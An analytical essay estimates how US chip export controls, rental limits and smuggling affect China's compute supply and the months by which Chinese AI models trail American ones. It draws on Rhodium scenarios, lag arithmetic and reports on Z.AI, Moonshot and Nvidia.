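Yao was speaking at a conference at Tsinghua University. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that some leading researchers there put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called compute the biggest disadvantage. He said that American developers have 10 to 100 times as much, and that meeting daily demand already uses "the vast majority of our compute".

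Customs records suggest that the US has only about seven times as much AI compute as China, so Lin's range looks high. It is more plausible for research alone. Suppose an American company has seven times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese company can spare only a fifth:

(7 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.2) = 17.5

The American company then has more than 17 times as much compute for research.

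Chinese executives have mixed motives when they talk about shortages. Complaining can help them get state support or excuse a weak product, but it also gives Washington evidence that its rules work. Lin's account is credible because it is specific and several colleagues broadly agreed with it. But Lin didn't distinguish between the chips Alibaba was not allowed to buy and those it could not afford.

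Tencent's spending on equipment fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba, which can produce its own chips and has better access to data centers abroad, did not have the same problem. Both companies are large and profitable, so a lack of money probably does not explain Tencent's cuts. The restrictions therefore seem to have delayed some of its investment, though nobody has shown how far this set back its models. Beijing may also have contributed to the delay, because in 2025 it told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

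Spending picked up once chips became easier to get. In 2026, SMIC made more chips and some H200s began to arrive. Rhodium expects AI infrastructure spending by the 13 Chinese companies it surveyed to rise 103% that year, after rising 33% in 2025. This suggests that some companies had money for chips in 2025 that they couldn't spend. It isn't proof, because investors also became more willing to fund companies in 2026 and the companies had new reasons to spend.

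### The late models

The most specific reports of delays appeared in November 2026, and all come from anonymous sources. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but did not. One person told Reuters that better American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. The same person said Z.AI had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new limits on renting chips could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

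The November rule can hardly explain why Z.AI missed its original date, since the rule took effect on November 19 and the model was still in training. Earlier chip shortages may have contributed, but the source mentioned only the American companies' safeguards, which are not export controls. Z.AI may also be less vulnerable to the rule than some rivals because it has partly switched on its own data center, which runs on Chinese chips.

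Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Z.AI has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is true, the company has partly made up for its limited access to compute by using compute more efficiently.

Moonshot depends more on rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial for developing Kimi K3. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

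That forecast describes an extreme case. BIS may grant licenses, and small rentals don't need one. Moonshot is also looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The rule covers Europe too, so only the Chinese chips would let Moonshot avoid it. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, so it has little reason to exaggerate a threat to its next product, but the people who spoke to Reuters may have had other motives.

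A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a model is four months behind when it comes out and its developer releases nothing for the next six months, the lag grows to ten months and averages seven over the period. With a year between models, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. Smaller updates reduce this effect. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Kimi K3.

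The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as constrained by both the government's limits on chips and the companies' limits on distillation. This makes the cause of any delay harder to identify. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rental rule began, so if the model comes out in March, the rule will not account for the whole delay, though its supporters may say it does.

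However, many observers probably overestimated how much the restrictions were slowing Chinese developers. Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the best American models at least six months earlier than many, including Amodei, had expected of a Chinese model, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk had suggested a Chinese model might get that close by the first quarter of 2027.

But Kimi K3 is less useful for judging how much chips matter, because Moonshot seems to have developed it with the Nvidia chips that the restrictions were supposed to deny it. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks before the release, Amodei had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Kimi K3 rivaled the best American models on several well-known tests, but it did much worse at hacking, so it did not refute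 that estimate.

### How long a lag a compute gap should cause

Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much a compute shortage might matter. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, report that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also let developers get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put this gain at about sixfold a year. *Effective compute*, which counts both, then grows by

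4.1 × 6 ≈ 25 times a year

If a rival has one *r*th of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms, it trails by the time the leader took to grow *r*-fold:

lag in years = ln *r* ÷ ln 25

For a rival with one seventh of the compute:

ln 7 ÷ ln 25 ≈ 0.6 years, or about 7 months

The result depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If American developers stopped enlarging their training runs and progress came from algorithms alone, effective compute would grow only sixfold a year, and the same shortage would cost more time:

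ln 7 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.09 years, or about 13 months

These are the lags for three sizes of gap:

| The rival's share of the leader's compute | Lag with 25-fold growth (months) | Lag with sixfold growth (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One seventh | 7 | 13 |
| One twelfth | 9 | 17 |
| One hundredth | 17 | 31 |

China has roughly one seventh of America's compute, and the worst case in Lin's range is one hundredth. In the first column, even a hundredfold shortage means a delay of less than a year and a half, because the frontier moves so quickly.

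The seven-month result fits the measured lag well, but several assumptions could be wrong:

- Both developers get new algorithms at the same time.
- They use the same share of their compute for the main training run.
- The ratio between them stays the same.
- Effective compute grows at a steady rate and determines how capable a model is.

The first assumption probably understates the rival's lag, even if American companies published everything, because some algorithms work better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If the benefit rises smoothly between those sizes, a rival with a seventh of the compute gets about 20% less from the method, and its lag grows from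 seven months to about eight. Several such methods would add more.

Steady growth in effective compute is also doubtful. OpenAI recently published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the trend may be different for other text, and a faster fall in loss does not mean that effective compute grew seven times faster. But if growth has sped up, the same compute gap now amounts to fewer months. If the growth rate doubled, from fivefold to 25-fold every six months, a sevenfold gap would amount to less than four months, though the Chinese model would be just as far behind in ability.

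### How much of the gap the restrictions caused

The calculation covers the whole compute gap, whatever caused it. The restrictions are responsible only for the part that Chinese companies would have closed if they could have bought chips freely. Spending gives a rough idea of what they could afford. By Rhodium's forecasts for 2026, the US will spend about 5.8 times as much on AI data centers as China. If Chinese companies had the same share of compute as of spending, they would trail by

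ln 5.8 ÷ ln 25 ≈ 0.55 years, or 6.5 months

On these numbers, the restrictions account for less than one of the seven months. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips. If they had spent twice as much, the ratio would be 2.9 and the lag about four months, so the restrictions would account for more than three months. Both estimates would be larger if the frontier grew more slowly. With sixfold growth, the restrictions would account for a little over one month at actual spending and about six months at twice that spending.

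The second case seems closer to the truth, because Tencent had money it couldn't spend on chips. Chinese companies also pay more for smuggled chips and get less from weaker domestic ones, so their money buys less compute than the same amount does in the US. This illustration is rough because it uses one year's spending to stand for chips bought over several years, and nobody knows how much more Chinese companies would have spent without the restrictions.

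### What Kaplan's figures change

Both sides can draw on a later account by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Outsiders had usually guessed too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining.

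Chinese developers have access to enough computing power for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take a single H100 about 4,000 years, but the chips in Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider, equal to about 34,000 H100s, could finish it in about six weeks. This makes Jensen Huang's argument that China has enough chips to train a frontier model more plausible. It also weakens any case for the restrictions that relies only on the computing power needed for the final training run.

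Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which limits what can be concluded from it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. In Nesov's example, Fable needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer algorithms are three times as efficient. To match Fable today, a developer would then still need both 10²⁶ operations and knowledge of the new algorithms.

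The second is that a Chinese developer may get a worse model from the same number of operations. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), which reports remarks by co-founder Sam McCandlish. If much of the American lead comes from better methods, the final training run was never the main obstacle for Chinese developers.

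Supporters of the restrictions can answer that finding better methods takes compute too. Kaplan himself still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A rival with equal labor but a seventh of the research compute would progress about 2.4 times more slowly (7^0.45). In a year it would make five months' worth of the leader's progress and fall another seven months behind. With Lin's hundredfold shortage, it would make less than two months' worth.

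Chinese developers' measured lag has stayed about the same or shrunk, instead of growing as the model predicts. The model may overstate the importance of compute, since its exponents are rough guesses. A more likely explanation is that Chinese developers don't have to discover everything themselves, because they can read published research, hire people who know the methods and train on the answers of American models. If so, their lag depends heavily on how well American companies keep secrets, which chip restrictions don't affect.

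Kaplan's figures therefore suggest that chip restrictions are less useful for stopping developers from training a particular model and more useful for slowing their research. They do not show that compute no longer matters. Anthropic supports the restrictions, so it had no obvious reason to publish figures that help Huang's case. But it also wants governments to regulate smaller training runs, and low figures for its own models support that proposal.

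### Training, experiments and serving users

A shortage of chips affects final training runs mostly by making them longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about two weeks on 100,000 H100s and nearly five months on 10,000. All else being equal, the developer with fewer chips would release its model more than four months later. Moonshot's reported dependence on chips abroad suggests that finding enough good chips in one place is difficult, but Kimi K3 shows that Moonshot had a way to do so until November.

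The restrictions have probably affected experiments more than final training runs, because experiments usually take more compute. A company short of chips can cut experiments to protect the final run, so outsiders see a good model released on time and never learn which ideas its researchers could not test. Lin's complaint about research and Yao's about caution both fit this pattern, but neither shows how many months of delay the missing experiments caused.

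The restrictions' effect on serving users differs by company. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports that ByteDance's Doubao app has about 380 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen app about 170 million and DeepSeek's about 130 million. Most of them probably pay nothing. At MiniMax, which publishes the numbers, only about 6% of consumer app users paid in 2025. Serving all these users takes chips, and companies can't easily turn them away without losing them to a competitor.

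DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training despite having so many users, according to the same report. It can keep that much for research partly because other companies serve most of the paying users of its open models.

Chinese companies are serving many more customers despite the restrictions. Z.AI's annualized revenue grew about 20-fold between January and August 2026, according to the Rhodium figures in Phoenix. Chinese developers have also raised prices recently, which may mean they are short of chips, though strong demand alone could explain it. With more chips, they might have grown faster or kept prices lower.

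Serving users and running experiments compete for the same chips. If Alibaba has to serve users with H100s because it can't get enough H20s, it has fewer H100s left for experiments. Restricting chips that are poor at training can therefore still slow the development of new models.

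## What looser or tighter rules would change

By 2030, Chinese companies could have only about 6% as much compute as the United States if restrictions are strictly enforced, or as much as 33% under a looser policy, according to two scenarios Rhodium Group published on December 2, 2026. In both scenarios, the number of chips China can make itself matters about as much as US policy.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

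In the looser scenario, President Trump takes a "transactional" approach. Chinese companies may keep renting American chips, but from the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting and smuggling, and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales.

Rhodium measures the gap as the compute installed in the US divided by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. The last column below converts its 2030 ratios into percentages:

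| Policy | Growth of Chinese chipmaking | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030, as a share of American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20% |
| Transactional | Strong | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 33% |
| Strict | Weak | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 6% |
| Strict | Strong | 12 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 20% |

The ratios make it look as if Chinese chipmaking matters much more under strict enforcement, where it moves the result from 17 to 5, than under a transactional policy, where it moves it from 5 to 3. But the percentages show that strong chipmaking adds about the same amount of compute in both cases, 13 or 14 points. It has a bigger effect on the ratio under strict enforcement because China then has little else. Switching from the transactional policy to strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 points as well. (This assumes that the American total is the same in both scenarios,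 and Rhodium's ratios are rounded, so the match is only approximate.)

Huang is in effect claiming that strict rules would make Chinese chipmaking strong and looser rules would keep it weak. If he is right, the gap in 2030 will be 5 to 1 under either policy, and strict rules will only gain a few years. If Chinese chipmaking would grow at the same pace either way, strict rules would reduce China's compute in 2030 by 40% to 70%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Beijing has pursued its own chips under both tight and loose American rules, and Huawei is limited more by the supply of memory and chipmaking machines than by a lack of orders.

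Washington's control over China's compute can also differ at the same ratio, depending on who owns the chips. Under the transactional policy, American companies would own much of that compute, and Washington could watch it or cut it off. China would own its chips under strict enforcement with strong Chinese chipmaking.

The result for 2027 depends mostly on renting and smuggling. Rhodium finds that strict enforcement doubles the gap that year, from 6:1 to 12:1. That is plausible, since rented and smuggled chips supply more than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. But enforcement can only end the rentals and stop new smuggling, not remove smuggled chips already in China, so some of the doubling has to come from American data centers growing faster than Chinese ones.

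Renting was also expected to grow before BIS restricted it in November. In October, ServerNews relayed a forecast that Chinese companies would rent 2.8 million H100 equivalents abroad by the end of 2027, up from about 1 million in 2026. If that forecast was sound, the November rule could prevent growth equal to about two years of Huawei's current output.

The current American advantage in compute is also uncertain. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts it at roughly 7 to 1, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1. Parrack also considers the objection that China could pool its compute while American companies keep competing with one another. If the US had seven times as much compute but divided it equally among five developers, and China gave all of its compute to one, each American developer would have only 1.4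 times as much as the Chinese one.

### What three million H200s would add

The largest direct sale that analysts have examined is three million H200s in one year. McGuire used that number for 2026 after Trump announced the sales, followed by 4.5 million in 2027. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so

3,000,000 × 1 H100e = 3 million H100e

3,000,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 3.4

Three million H200s equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate. They would raise the compute inside China from about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to 5 million. The gain for serving users would be even larger, because the H200's memory is 1.43 times as fast as the H100's. Measured by memory speed, the shipment equals 4.3 million H100s.

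McGuire concludes that, even with generous assumptions about Huawei, China could not make as much compute in a year before 2028 or 2029. In McGuire's high case, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, but at 0.5 H100e each, that is only 2 million H100e.

McGuire also calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each could build a data center about three times as powerful as the largest of late 2025. Data centers have grown since then, and each company's 750,000 chips would equal about two thirds of SpaceX's Colossus 2 today. That would still be more than enough to train a model like Kimi K3.

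What happened was much smaller:

| Stage | H200-class chips |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3,000,000 |
| Companies asked to sell | 3,400,000 |
| Washington approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | More than 879,000 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 25 | At most about 96,000 |

The figure of 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong comes from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne that cites two people familiar with the matter. If Beijing let the chips in, they would add about 30% to the compute inside China. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $15 billion, and Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold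 yet, some may have come through other sellers, or the sources may have exaggerated.

Nvidia has since halted these shipments without giving a reason or saying whether the halt is permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing also keeps most of the chips out, so withdrawing the licenses, as in Rhodium's strict scenario, would change little for now.

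### Did sales make China dependent?

The case for selling Nvidia chips to China depends on Chinese buyers preferring them, Beijing allowing the purchases, and Washington getting something in return. The evidence is good for the first, poor for the second and mixed for the third.

Chinese companies have mostly stayed with Nvidia when they could. They bought about 1.5 million H20s while Huawei was selling alternatives, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train a model on Ascend chips. Chinese buyers also pay high prices for the Nvidia chips they can get. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a Chinese university's purchase in October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, about $65,000. By late October, the quoted price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year. Buyers may not pay the quoted price, and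 scarcity pushes prices up even if they are willing to switch, but prices would hardly rise this far if Huawei could supply a good substitute in quantity.

Developers' preference for Nvidia's chips is weaker for serving users. Tao quotes Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute as saying that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many of these tasks. An open-source project that adapts serving software to Huawei's Ascend chips supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. So the software that was supposed to keep developers on Nvidia's chips began spreading to Huawei's while Nvidia was still selling to China.

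Beijing has kept out most of the approved H200s, even though Chinese companies wanted to buy them. This counts against McGuire's view that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because the H200 is much better than the H20. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, though it may have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

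Denying China something it badly needs has given Washington more leverage than past sales have. The best example of Washington using chips to get something from Beijing is a deal on rare-earth magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington had agreed to H20 sales as part of that deal. Washington's leverage came from lifting a ban, not from threatening a customer that had come to depend on American chips. In the 2025 trade talks, China also asked for high-bandwidth memory, which Washington was withholding too.

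Beijing has not yet made a concession to keep sales going. The dependence argument could still prove right over a longer period, since Washington has never allowed steady sales for long enough to test it. But dependence would grow only if the Chinese government let it, and the current government has refused twice.

### What each course costs

Tight rules cost Nvidia less than the size of the Chinese market suggests. McGuire says China supplied 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company now leaves Chinese data center sales out of its forecast. Three million H200s at $25,000 each would bring in $75 billion, or about 17% of a year's data center revenue at the latest rate. Tight rules would therefore cost Nvidia a great deal if Beijing were willing to buy, but most of that money isn't available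 today under any American policy. Customers elsewhere are also waiting months for Nvidia's newer chips, which reduces the loss further.

Chinese retaliation could do more harm, and it would fall on other industries, such as carmaking, that would gain little directly from a longer American lead in AI. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping limits on exporting them. In a truce a few weeks later, Beijing suspended the limits and Washington shelved its rule on companies half-owned by blacklisted ones. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China dominant in critical raw materials and the US and its allies dominant in semiconductors, so each side can hurt the other.

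Rhodium thinks that fear of retaliation and the changing influence of technology advisers in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing fully to either scenario. It warns that Beijing will keep working toward self-reliance even on this "muddled path", so Washington could end up with neither a large lead in compute nor a China that depends on American technology.

Both policies affect US relations with other countries. Goujon and colleagues argue that the US can't match the scale of China's market and factories alone and needs to combine its demand and production with those of its partners. Under tight limits on chipmaking machines, Dutch and Japanese companies have to give up sales. The transactional policy would strain relations with Malaysia and Indonesia instead. If Chinese customers have to rent from American cloud companies, data centers in those two countries lose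 the same tenants they would lose under strict rules, and their American competitors get the business.

The Southeast Asian industry is already under pressure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries in the region. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of this goes beyond what the November rule requires, probably because companies would rather lose sales than risk an investigation.

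Few Chinese companies would accept American supervision to rent chips legally if they could easily smuggle them or rent them through a front company. Rhodium therefore treats enforcement against both routes as a precondition for either policy.

Nanos and colleagues estimate, partly from private data, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million H100s, well above Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling through 2025 but within its range. In public trade statistics, China reports server imports from Taiwan 75 times as large as the exports to China that Taiwan reports. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are a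 better clue to smuggling. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

BIS has little money to pursue this trade. According to City Journal, the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than the bureau's yearly enforcement budget, and the administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget by 77%. But a larger budget wouldn't have prevented the delay in acting against Megaspeed. Rhodium describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of the company after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted action. Commerce listed it on November 23, after the scandal over Jensen Huang broke.

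### Forecasts of a wider lag

In most published forecasts, Chinese models fall further behind through 2027, but not by years. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap over that period. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. That would be a modest increase from the four to eight months in most of the 2026 measurements, and hardly any change from Wang's estimate that American developers already lead by six to nine months.

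Applying the earlier lag formula to Rhodium's ratios gives similar numbers. The two columns use the same two rates of growth in effective compute as before:

| US-China compute gap | Lag with 25-fold yearly growth (months) | Lag with sixfold growth (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 to 1 | 6 | 11 |
| 7 to 1 | 7 | 13 |
| 12 to 1 | 9 | 17 |
| 17 to 1 | 11 | 19 |

At the faster rate, increasing the US compute advantage from 6 to 12 times China's total adds less than three months to the US lead. Even 17 times as much compute wouldn't produce the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. A 12 month lead would require 25 times as much. Anthropic's forecast is easier to defend if the frontier slows down, or if American companies also succeed in blocking distillation and keeping their methods secret.

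### The bills before Congress

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four bills that would tighten the rules, and none of them had become law by early December 2026. They would affect different parts of Rhodium's scenarios:

- **Remote Access Security Act:** The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in July. By covering data centers inside the US, it would let BIS restrict the American rentals that the transactional policy relies on.
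- **AI Overwatch Act:** By giving Congress notice of sensitive sales, it would make another large H200 approval harder.
- **Chip Security Act:** It would help to stop smuggling, which both scenarios require.
- **MATCH Act:** Of the four, it bears most directly on whether the gap in the strict scenario ends at 17 to 1 or 5 to 1, because chipmaking machines largely determine how many chips China can make by 2030.

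Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation on remote access and chipmaking equipment. Tao reports that Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, said in late November that he expected both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress. The Democrats won the midterm elections that month, but many of them support tighter controls too.

The administration may also act without Congress. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Four days later, Huang told the Senate that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China.

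The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced. Attaching the measures to the annual defense bill, as some members want, would be the quickest way to pass them in time.
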